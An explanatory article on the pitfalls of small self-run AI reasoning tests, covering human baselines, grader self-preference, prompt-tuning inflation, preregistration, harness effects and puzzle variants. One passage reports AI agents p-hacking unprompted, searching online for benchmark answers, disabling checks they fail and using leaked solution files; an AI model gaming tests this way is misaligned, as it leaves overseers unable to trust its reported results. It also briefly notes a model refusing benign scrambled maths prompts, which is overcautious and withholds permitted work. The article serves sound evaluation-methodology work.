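# Evaluating AI reasoning when a test is self-administered, uses one model, and lacks human baselines or independent scoring

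## What a small self-run reasoning test leaves open

A reasoning test for an AI model is a set of problems that the model has to work out rather than look up, plus a way of scoring the answers. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and individual users write a few puzzles of their own and post the results. Many of these tests are self-administered, meaning that the person or organisation making the claim controls the problems, the runs and the scoring.

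Even a careful, honest self-administered test can leave readers unable to tell what its score means, because quite different circumstances would have produced the same score. Laboratories face the same difficulty as amateurs when they test their own models on their own problems, and they have more money at stake in the result.

### The parts of a test

An item is one question or problem with its own score. A scenario is the underlying situation or puzzle from which the tester makes one or more items. For example, four people crossing a bridge at night with one torch is a scenario, and the tester can make any number of items from it by changing the people's walking speeds. A run is one attempt at an item by a model or a person.

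The harness is the software that sets the model's prompt, memory, tools and limits during the test. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses. Elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings so that a model shows what it can do. A scorer then compares the model's answers with an answer key, which contains the correct answers or the conditions an answer must meet. The scorer may be a person, a program or a language model (a model grader). Some tests also have a comparison group. If the group consists of people, their scores are a human baseline, provided that the group is described, the items are the same, and the conditions and scoring rules are stated.

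Even if all of these parts work properly, the test can still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses this in its *Best Practice* (2026). The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define the capability precisely before running a test, and to measure its component skills separately so that one does not distort the results for another. For example, a test of "logical reasoning" partly measures memory if it uses famous riddles, and partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions if it accepts answers only in a strict data format.

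### Seventeen out of twenty

Suppose a person writes 20 logic puzzles, gives them to one model, marks the answers herself and reports 17 correct. She does not say how many scenarios the puzzles are based on, or what she tried before the runs she reports.

If the 17 answers are right, she has shown that some model solved some problem at least once, which can be worth knowing. Most readers, though, will take her 85% score as a measure of how often this model, or models in general, solve puzzles of this kind. There are four gaps in the evidence for that broader claim, and each allows a different explanation of her score.

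Because the tester ran the test herself, the score may reflect which puzzles and prompts she kept. Even without being dishonest, she may have thrown out puzzles that seemed unclear once the model had failed them, or reworded the prompt until the answers improved. If she wrote 25 puzzles and dropped five failures as badly worded, a score of 17 out of 20 (85%) would be 17 out of 25 (68%) on the full set.

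A test of one model, perhaps on one scenario, can't rule out that the model happened to suit the puzzles. The model may have seen many puzzles of this sort in training, while its nearest competitor might have solved only six. If all 20 puzzles are variations on one situation, a single trick may answer most of them, and 17 correct answers would then be closer to one success than to 17 independent ones.

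Without a human baseline, a high score may only mean that the puzzles are easy. A score of 85% is remarkable if educated adults score 30% on the same items, but not if schoolchildren score 95%. A low score may mean that the model reasons badly or that the puzzles are too ambiguous for anyone to solve.

Without independent scoring, the marking may have been too generous. An independent scorer is someone who did not write the test or run it and has no stake in the result. The puzzle-writer does not meet that definition. She knows the intended answers and may recognize what the model meant even when its answer is incomplete. If she accepted three half-right answers, a stricter marker would report 14 correct answers, or 70%.

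Fixing one of these gaps does little to fix the others. For example, a strict independent scorer would catch the half-right answers but could not know about the five discarded puzzles.

### Eleven models and ten hidden rules

The same gaps appear in work by people who know about them. *Numberwang*, posted on 16 January 2025 by eggsyntax and ncase (both online handles), describes a pilot experiment on whether language models can carry out a simplified form of science. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether such models reason in any general sense or only recombine what they learned in training, and the authors hoped that testing the models' ability to form hypotheses would help settle the question.

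In the game, the model sees three lists of whole numbers that obey a hidden rule. It proposes hypotheses about the rule and writes five new lists to test them, and the harness reports which of the five fit. The model can go on for up to 19 rounds before it commits to a final answer. Some rules are simple, such as "there are no repeated numbers in the list". Others are hard, such as one in which each number is the first non-zero digit of the previous number divided by 17. The test used 10 rules, sampled from 60 candidates and spread evenly over the range of difficulty. Each of 11 well-known models had one conversation per rule.

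Twelve of the 110 runs succeeded, a mean success rate of 11%. Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a common nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) found four rules, and OpenAI's o1-preview found three. Five other models found one each, and four found none. Without the two leaders, the mean would have been under 6%. *Numberwang* called the result ambiguous because most models were bad at the task but the newest ones showed some ability.

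Some of that certainly reflects formatting rather than reasoning. The prompt required each reply to end in JSON, a strict data format, and about a quarter of the replies, mostly from the smaller models, were not valid. On average, two of a model's ten rules ended in an unrecoverable formatting error, which scored zero even if the model might have found the rule. Memory may have raised scores elsewhere. One rule that the authors had expected to be hard turned out easier, and they suspected this was because it resembled the hailstone sequence, a well-known piece of recreational mathematics that appears often in training data.

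The top score needs particular care because Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which earned it, was also the grader. During play, Sonnet decided whether each proposed list fitted the hidden rule, so any mistake gave the player false evidence. At the end, it judged whether the player's answer was equivalent to the real rule, by majority over three judgements and under instructions to be fairly lenient. Model graders can overrate their own outputs more than those of unrelated models, which is called self-preference. Nothing in the pilot shows that Sonnet favoured itself, but the design cannot rule it out. The authors had also spent about seven hours refining the prompt, largely with Sonnet as the trial subject, and they said the prompt might suit it best.

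The gap between Sonnet and o1-preview could also be due to chance. Sonnet found five rules in the first run. The authors then noticed that they had left out two of the three example lists for the last two rules. They reran those rules for every model, and Sonnet's score dropped to four. On two further reruns it scored 30%. Sonnet's scores on the same ten rules therefore ranged from three to five, and o1-preview's three falls within that range, so the pilot gives no good reason to rank Sonnet above o1-preview.

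A low score can also mean that the tester did not draw out the model's best performance. One reader of the post guessed that Sonnet could solve at least 70% of the full 60 rules with better tools, such as a way to write a hypothesis as a short program and check it against every list seen so far. The project team replied that there was perhaps a 30% chance of achieving that within a day or two of trying. The authors had held back partly because they did not want to publish methods for making models better at research.

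The authors played four rounds against each other and succeeded every time, in two to eleven turns. But they used rules outside the ten that the models faced (such as "list contains a 3"), the details of the game differed, and the players had designed the experiment themselves. They warned against treating the games as an official baseline. When a reader urged them to put ordinary people through the same test, they replied that it would be good to do but might exceed the project's resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends baselines because they help to show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The pilot has no such reference point for its mean score of 11%.

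Almost every weakness above is known only because the authors disclosed it. They wrote a preregistration, a statement of the procedure made before collecting the data, and eggsyntax (2024) put it online with the code in *numberwang-pilot*. They sampled the ten rules from a larger pool instead of hand-picking them. They printed the rules and the prompt, listed the limitations, and reported the discarded score of five as well as the official four.

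The published transcripts let a reader check the grader's decisions, which a summary table would not show. In one transcript, the rule o1-preview has to find is that the number of elements in the list must be prime. It tries lists of zero, one, two and three elements but never four, and concludes that any list of at least two integers fits the rule. It failed to test its hypothesis. But the grader also rejected the list 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, which fits the rule as written because it has three elements. That decision is defensible, since the game was about whole numbers, but the written rule doesn't require them, and o1-preview included that requirement in its final answer.

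### A borrowed human score

The pilot had no baseline of its own and relied on a famous one. The game derives from an experiment that Wason (1960) described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. *Numberwang* wrongly dates the experiment to 2019. Wason asked 29 psychology undergraduates to discover a rule governing three numbers and told them that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. They wrote down further triples, learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Most students first announced a narrower rule, such as numbers going up in twos, after trying only triples that agreed with it.

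The post gives the human success rate as about 20%, but warns that Wason's example was deliberately misleading and that he tested only one rule, which the authors rated the easiest of their ten. Both warnings are right, and Wason's test differs from the post's in other ways too.

| | Students, 1960 | Models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Takers | 29 undergraduates | 11 language models |
| Rules | One, very broad | Ten, from easy to very hard |
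| Opening examples | One, chosen to mislead | Three |
| Advice to look for counterexamples | None | Repeated in the prompt |
| After a wrong final answer | Told so, and free to continue | Run over |
| Successes | 6 of 29 at the first announcement, 21 of 29 eventually | 12 of 110 |

The last two rows matter most. Only 20% of students were right on their first announcement, but those who were wrong could carry on for up to 45 minutes. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, 10 were right the next time. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 students (72%) eventually found the rule. The 20% figure is the closer comparison for the models, since they had only one final answer, but quoting it alone as "20% of humans" leaves out the students who succeeded later.

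A deeper problem is that Wason designed his task so that people who sought only confirming evidence would almost certainly go wrong, not to measure how good people are at finding rules. The students' low score shows how well that design worked, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of general rule-finding. Against that score, the models' 11% makes them look half as good as students, while Sonnet's 40% makes it look twice as good. Neither comparison means much without scores from people who have played the same ten rules.

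### After the pilot

Eggsyntax and ncase intended the pilot as a rehearsal for a full study, planned to run through April 2025. The full study would have replaced number lists with small invented worlds, in which objects with nonsense names obey randomly generated causal laws. For example, a "zorple" might double its "zibblosity" whenever somebody "splorficated" it. No training data could contain such a world, so this design would have dealt with the worry about memory. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, a list of projects from a research programme, names a team of six for the study. In *zorple-science*, eggsyntax (2024) labelled the code very much a work in progress. A public index recorded in April 2025 that the code had last changed in February. Full results do not appear to have been published.

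Other groups have studied the same question. Three months before the pilot, *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 50 hidden rules about three numbers. A model could try up to 30 test cases per rule before making a single final guess, written as a line of Python code. The best model got 14 rules right, or 28%. By 2026 the top scores were far higher. Jhaveri and colleagues ran 11 models on 80 games of Wason's type, and with a plain prompt, success ranged from 6% to 73%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced numbers with categories of things (the player sees a few vertebrates and must work out that the rule is "animal"), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 of 100 games.

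Part of that rise comes from more lenient scoring. The WILT models had one final guess, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues counted a game as won if any guess over 45 turns was correct, and a player in the category game could keep guessing after being told a guess was wrong, up to a limit of 20 turns. It is therefore a coincidence that Gemini's 73% is so close to the 72% of Wason's students who eventually found the rule, since the students had one rule to find and the 80 games used 16. Comparisons within a single study are safer. On the same 80 games, under the same scoring, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 11%. That gap is too wide to be explained by scoring rules, and it suggests that the poor results of early 2025 had a lot to do with the models available then.

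Grading is still a problem in the category game, where each model answered its own queries as well as playing, as Sonnet did in the pilot. This time a human annotator checked a sample of the answers and agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5.2-Chat, so bad feedback is unlikely to have distorted the top score. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both 2026 studies, so 75% is better read as a minimum for the best systems at the end of 2026 than as an estimate of their performance.

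## Fixing the claim and the procedure before the first run

The puzzle-writer threw out five badly worded puzzles after the model had failed them. Anyone who controls a whole test makes many decisions like this, and most look reasonable individually. Together they can raise a score substantially, even if every answer is scored accurately. The remedy is to make these decisions before the results are known and to keep a record that other people can check.

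### How late decisions raise a score

Suppose a model solves 70% of a certain kind of puzzle, and a tester hopes to report at least 80%. On 20 new puzzles, that requires at least 16 right answers. If she runs the puzzles once and reports the result, she has a 24% chance of reaching 80% by luck.

If she checks the score after 10 puzzles, stops early if the model has eight or more right, and otherwise carries on to 20, her chance of reporting at least 80% rises to 43%.

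Dropping runs can raise the score more. The model fails six of the 20 puzzles on average. If the tester blames those failures on glitches and runs the six again, the model should get about four of them right, for a total of about 18. Some reruns are justified, and *Numberwang* handled its reruns fairly by including every model, even though the leader lost a point as a result.

Changing the pass rule can change the score even more. If a model solves 70% of puzzles on a single attempt, it will pass 97% when it gets three attempts at each and any correct one counts, provided that the attempts are independent. In practice, a model that fails a puzzle once is likely to fail it again, so the real figure would be lower. Both rules are defensible, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing both scores will tend to choose the one that gives the higher score.

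### Five prompts and one reported score

Rewording the prompt is harder to object to, because finding a prompt that works is a legitimate part of testing. Suppose the tester tries five prompts, each on 20 fresh puzzles, and reports only the best score. Assume that the model's true accuracy is 70% with every prompt and that the puzzles are independent.

1. A score on 20 puzzles varies by chance. Its standard deviation, the typical size of that variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) = 0.102, or 10.2 percentage points.
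2. The highest of five independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The expected best score is therefore 70 + 1.16 × 10.2, or about 82%.

The bell curve is an approximation, since a score on 20 puzzles moves in steps of five points. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 16.3 right answers out of 20, which also rounds to 82%. The tester will get at least one score of 80% or more about three times in four.

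| Prompts tried | Expected best score, 20 puzzles each | Expected best score, 200 puzzles each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 76% | 72% |
| 5 | 82% | 74% |
| 10 | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 88% | 76% |

The inflation is greatest in small tests. If the tester used the same 20 puzzles for all five prompts, the scores would tend to rise and fall together, which would reduce the inflation but not eliminate it. If one prompt really were better than the others, the top score would partly reflect that, but it would still overstate how well the chosen prompt does on new puzzles. To get an unbiased figure, she can run the winning prompt once on puzzles she has not used, where the expected score in this example is 70%.

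Public rankings of models have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They estimate that the top score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high because it was selected as the highest. That is far less than 12 points, largely because luck affects a score on 500 tasks less than a score on 20. The error still matters because seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

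### An individual, a developer, or the model itself

A person working alone usually has no reviewer and often keeps no notes on failed attempts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes an imaginary researcher who rewords the instructions, changes the output format and adjusts the model's randomness setting until she gets the result she wants. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Replication is a weak defence against it. The researcher chose the reported prompt because it produced her result, so a sceptic who reruns that prompt on the same model may well get a similar one.

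A developer testing its own model has more choices that can flatter the result. Carro, Burnell and colleagues list several in *PREP-Eval*: reporting only the benchmarks the model does well on, testing it on its training data, showing comparisons only when they are favourable, and picking the most favourable metric. They also looked at recent system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, from some of the largest companies, and found very little information about whether the companies had run other benchmarks and left them out. An outsider therefore can't tell how much selection went into a given score, though this doesn't prove that the score is inflated.

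The third case is newer, since AI agents have only recently become able to carry out whole studies, including tests of models like themselves. Thomas and colleagues cite two studies which found that such systems often p-hack without being told to. An agent may also be able to access the scoring system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes search for benchmark answers online, disable checks that they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment. If the model also wrote the puzzles, it may have made the same mistake in the answer key as in its answer, which would then be marked correct. A person who delegates a test to a model should therefore check the key independently, store the key and the plan where the model cannot read or change them, and have separate software count the runs instead of relying on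 the model's summary of what it tried.

### Writing the plan

The claim comes first because the rest of the plan depends on it. To show that a model can solve a certain puzzle at least once, a tester needs little more than the transcript and the number of attempts. To claim how often the model succeeds, the tester needs a pass rule, exclusions and a stopping rule, all written down before the first run that counts. A plan for a small puzzle test might look like this:

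| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The named model version solves more than half of new seating puzzles of a stated size at the first attempt |
| Items | 60 puzzles, written and checked before any run |
| Pass rule | At least 40 of the 60 final answers match the key |
| Exclusions | A puzzle comes out only if two people who have not seen the model's answers agree that it has no unique solution |
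| Invalid replies | One rerun with identical settings, then marked wrong |
| Stopping rule | Stop after all 60 puzzles, without looking at the score before then |

If the puzzles are independent, a model that solves half of such puzzles on average would solve at least 40 of the 60 less than 1% of the time, so a pass would be good evidence for the claim.

The rule on invalid replies deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *Numberwang*, many replies were badly formatted, and handling them differently could have changed the results considerably. In the template from Thomas and colleagues, the researcher defines an invalid reply, states what happens to it, and sets the rate of invalid replies above which she will abandon the model.

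### Preregistering it

A tester who keeps her plan private can change it without anyone noticing. She can rule this out by preregistering the plan, as *Numberwang* did. The Network considers preregistration best practice and says evaluators should document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model.

The strength of a preregistration depends partly on who holds the record. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes predictions written to files before the matching data existed, with each file's time and hash stored in the project's own repository. The paper acknowledges that these are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so it can show that the file is the same as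 when someone recorded the hash. But if only the tester holds the record, readers have to trust her about when she made it. Registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted avoid this problem by dating the plan themselves, and they suit small tests as well as large ones.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes that pass criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword. Its preregistration file therefore contains the exact prompts and the scripts that judge the answers, as well as the predictions and pass criteria.

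A good plan allows for things going wrong. Carro and colleagues let evaluators revise a registered plan if they document and justify each departure from it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four studies of harnesses, uses a stricter rule. Under the plan for its fourth study, registered with OSF on 3 November 2026, any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict for that study. This rule keeps testers from deciding afterwards that a deviation was harmless, though few will want to bind themselves so tightly.

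Another common problem is that the tester has already seen some of the data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discloses two trial comparisons whose results were known before the plan existed. Its headline figures exclude all 99 results involving the two pairs of models in those trials, not just the results from the trials themselves. Someone who has been playing with a model for weeks can likewise list the puzzles she has already tried and leave them out.

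The benefit to readers is clearest when predictions fail. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed the direction and size of 13 expected outcomes, with fallback text for each possible failure, before scoring the reserved part of its data exactly once. Nine outcomes matched the predictions. Without the plan, readers would have had trouble learning about the four that didn't.

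Preregistering a test of a released language model doesn't prove that the plan came before the data, because a tester can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, keep the version that worked and register it the next day. A drug trial takes years, so a plan dated before the trial must have come before the data. For language models, Thomas and colleagues suggest registering the test with a precise rule for choosing a model that does not exist yet, then running it on the first eligible model to appear.

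The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020 as human- or AI-written. The researchers presumed that humans wrote all the reviews, which predate public chatbots, so a setup that labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written counted as a successful hack. Across 20 models and 11 setups, about 74% of the successful hacks on this task failed on the next model released. On the other task, a comparison of food diaries, the figure was about 73%. After the researchers registered their own experiment in March 2026, six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on the first new one.

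That filter is useful, though roughly a quarter of the hacks got through it. It also cannot help when the claim is about one particular model that is already available. The best protection then is a set of items that nobody has run yet.

### Tuning prompts on separate items

The Network's guidance is the most authoritative current statement on how to keep such items. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it on 23 July 2026 as the Network's first best practice document, completed to coincide with a meeting in Seoul. It calls tuning on the same data that produces the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

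- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, which the evaluators do not look at until tuning is over and use only for the reported score.

The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. That caveat is essential for a small test. If the puzzle-writer applied the percentages to her 20 puzzles, she would have four to six left for the evaluation, too few to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Even with 100 puzzles, a model whose true accuracy is 70% would have a score with a standard deviation of about nine points on an evaluation set of 25, compared with about five points on a set of 75. Someone who plans to compare only three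 or four prompts would do better to reverse the proportions and use most of her puzzles for the final score.

When items are scarce, another option is to split them repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first finish tuning and freeze a shortlist of prompts. They then randomly divide items that were not used in tuning into two parts. They use one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to score the prompts, then average the results over many such divisions. An item can change roles between divisions but has only one role in each. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, simply reporting the winning prompt's score could be too optimistic, and the choice of method could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped at all.

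The Network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It explicitly excludes building a new test, so anyone who writes their own puzzle set has to adapt it. Much of its detail comes from NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a voluntary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released this initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Readers looking for it may find the centre responsible, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under the name used in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super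 Intelligence.

### Freezing the version and keeping the logs

Once the prompt is final, everything else should stay fixed too. Developers update models without changing the name that users see, and a harness can change just as much. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, one company's harness appeared three times with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the three entries solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. If a harness changed like that during a test, the tester would have no single score to report.

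To guard against an unannounced change of model, the physics study's software compares the model identifier returned by every call with the exact version named in the plan, and stops the run if they differ. This check cannot catch a change the provider makes without altering the identifier, so the record should also include the date of each run.

The Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, plus the grader's output if a model did the grading. The logs should also record the provider, the version of the test code and all the settings. Evaluators should label each run as debugging, tuning or final scoring, and note which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. The notes on discarded settings allow a reader to repeat the best-of-five calculation and discount the 82% if the evaluators tried five prompts on 20 puzzles each. The score needs no such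 discount if they used only one prompt, chosen in advance.

### Sealed test data

A tester who holds the answers can always break her own rules. Sealed test data prevents this because a host keeps the items and the answer key, runs the model and publishes the score. NIST began a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party and applies the same metrics to every model.

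This arrangement prevents most of the late decisions described above, because a developer that has never seen the items cannot drop awkward ones or tune a prompt on them. It could still submit several versions of a model and advertise the best, but NIST's *AITE Overview* states that the website publishes every submitted system's results and names the organization behind it, so readers can count the attempts.

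AITE started with three tests and results from one example model, and it will accept very few more tests and models in its first phase. In the tests, models interpret images related to quantum devices (641 trials), human genetic variants (10,000) and public safety events (3,000). None of them tests general reasoning. NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For now, someone with a set of logic puzzles will get more from applying the idea themselves than from the programme. They can give 30 puzzles and the answer key to a colleague, finish tuning without them, and ask the colleague to run the final test once.

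### When developers and outsiders get different scores

If selection and settings matter this much, developers' scores should tend to be higher than those outsiders get on the same test. The best recent evidence that they are comes from a neighbouring field, the study of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested such models on MTEB, a standard set of tests, using a range of plausible instructions, and compared the results with the models' reported scores. For most models, the reported score was above the median of the outside results. If the reported scores had come from typical instructions, only about half would have been above it. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but stresses that it need not be deliberate, since a developer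 may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

With reasoning and coding models, the harness can change scores more than the prompt does. *SWE-Test* (2026), a test of finding software vulnerabilities, reports results for two models, each run in its own developer's harness and in a neutral one called Terminus 2. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its developer's harness and 3.7% in the neutral one, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% and 0%. The same outside team produced all four scores, so differing incentives don't explain the gaps. Doing less work doesn't explain Kimi's lower score either, because it made more tool calls in the neutral harness. Two models are too few to estimate the usual size of the effect, but these results show that a developer and an outsider could report very different scores for the same model without either having done anything wrong.

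Leaderboard data from more models support the same conclusion, although they don't come from a controlled experiment. Among the models that appeared on the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two harnesses, *Coding Agents Have Converged* found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst harness. The median gap between the best and worst model in a single harness was 12 points. Reporting a score with the model but not the harness therefore omits something that can affect the score as much as the model does.

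A large gap can also mean that the outsider has made a mistake or that the provider is serving a degraded copy of the model. The Network therefore advises evaluators to check, on their exploratory items, that their results roughly agree with the developer's, and to investigate any substantial difference. But an outsider who adjusts the settings until the scores agree will reproduce whatever selection went into the developer's figure. It is safer to look for a specific fault, such as a shortened context or a wrong template, fix it if it exists, and otherwise report both scores with the settings that produced them.

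## Using several scenarios and counting them correctly

The plan calls for 60 seating puzzles, but the tester could meet it by writing 60 versions of the same puzzle. A high score would then show only that the model can handle that puzzle.

### What one question can hide

Several tests published in 2026 use a single question, which asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this question 20 times under each of six prompts. Without further instructions, the model never gave the right answer. It was right 30% of the time when the prompt described the user's car and where it was parked, 85% when the prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result in turn, and 100%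 when the prompt combined everything Jo had tried. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Sonnet 4.6, which scored 100% with the four-step instruction alone, but 0% and 30% when the instruction was part of two longer prompts.

A tester with only this question could truthfully report almost any score. Even if she chose one prompt in advance, she would not know why the model succeeded or failed.

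A correct answer may come from memory. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and asked them to continue the text. One model reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and models that remembered more riddles tended to solve more of them. A correct answer may also come from bad reasoning. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, one model correctly recommended driving in four of ten runs, but only because of a calculation about calories and emissions.

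A model may fail a test because of the wording or because it misread the request. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of competition mathematics problems and told each model how to unscramble it. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks. Someone who had tried just one scrambled problem might have concluded that Claude couldn't do the mathematics.

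### Building a set of scenarios

The first step is to define the kind of reasoning narrowly enough that an outsider could decide whether a new puzzle belongs. For example, a puzzle-writer might want to know whether a model can find the quickest schedule when people have to share a resource. The bridge puzzle is one scenario that tests this. Four people take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a bridge. At most two can cross together, at the slower one's pace, and they have only one torch, which must be carried on every crossing. The obvious method is for the fastest walker to escort the others one by one, which takes 19 minutes. Sending the two slowest people across together takes 17, which is the best possible time.

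Next, she lists the features that should affect the answer (the walking times, the capacity of the bridge, the need for a torch) and those that should not (the names, the order in which the puzzle lists the walkers, what they are carrying). She can use this list to write controlled variants that each change one feature.

| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Times of 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
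| Names and setting | Four robots share one lamp in a tunnel | 17 minutes |
| Order | The puzzle lists the slowest walker first | 17 minutes |
| Irrelevant fact | The bridge is 40 metres long | 17 minutes |
| Numbers, same method | Times of 2, 3, 7 and 11 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Numbers, different method | Times of 1, 4, 5 and 10 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Rule | All four can cross together | 10 minutes |

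The second change of numbers makes the escort method faster (21 minutes against 23), which is easy to overlook. A model that has memorized the trick will get the answer wrong, and so will a tester who assumes the trick still works. The tester should recompute the answer for every variant, preferably with a short program that tries all the schedules.

A set of scenarios needs some changes that preserve the answer and some that alter it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why. A model that relies on memory may fail when the wording changes and repeat the old answer when the meaning changes, whereas a model that reasons should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists further alterations, including two that are easy to make, typing errors and versions of a problem that have no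 solution.

All the puzzles in the table still come from one scenario. To draw conclusions about scheduling in general, the tester needs unrelated scenarios, such as cooks sharing an oven or trains sharing a single track. If someone who knew the solution to one puzzle could reuse it for another, the two probably count as one scenario. Lin gives the example of a moral reasoning test that is too narrow because it uses only trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies, and leaves out matters such as care and virtue.

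Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, turned the car wash question into a much broader test. They defined the underlying failure as overlooking an unmet condition because irrelevant numbers invite a calculation. They then wrote scenarios of four kinds:

- a tool that lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water
- an unsuitable place, such as 50 metres underwater for a lighter
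- an impossibility of time or biology, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain
- a substitute that the rules don't accept, such as a photograph of banknotes.

The finished set has 1,145 items, with at most five from each starting scenario. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, so the car wash failure also occurs in other scenarios. But Wu and colleagues kept items that a strong model had failed and rewrote those where it had avoided the trap. They say the test exposes weaknesses but doesn't estimate how common they are. The puzzle-writer did the reverse and dropped puzzles that her model had failed.

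Every variant also needs checking. Golikov and colleagues used a program to reverse each transformation and confirm that doing so recovered the original problem. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer, they reworded the puzzle to rule that answer out. This is a good way to find ambiguities, as long as the tester does it on trial runs and not on the runs she reports.

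### What altered items have revealed

The best-known early example concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In one classic task, a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the test-taker has to say what the person thinks is inside. Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new tasks like this so that models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) made the bag transparent in one variation. The person could then see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were still opaque. New wording did not rule out memory, because the plot was still familiar.

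A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea on a larger scale in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 variants from each. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it most, by up to 65%. In a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, some models subtracted five kiwis that were described as smaller than average. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

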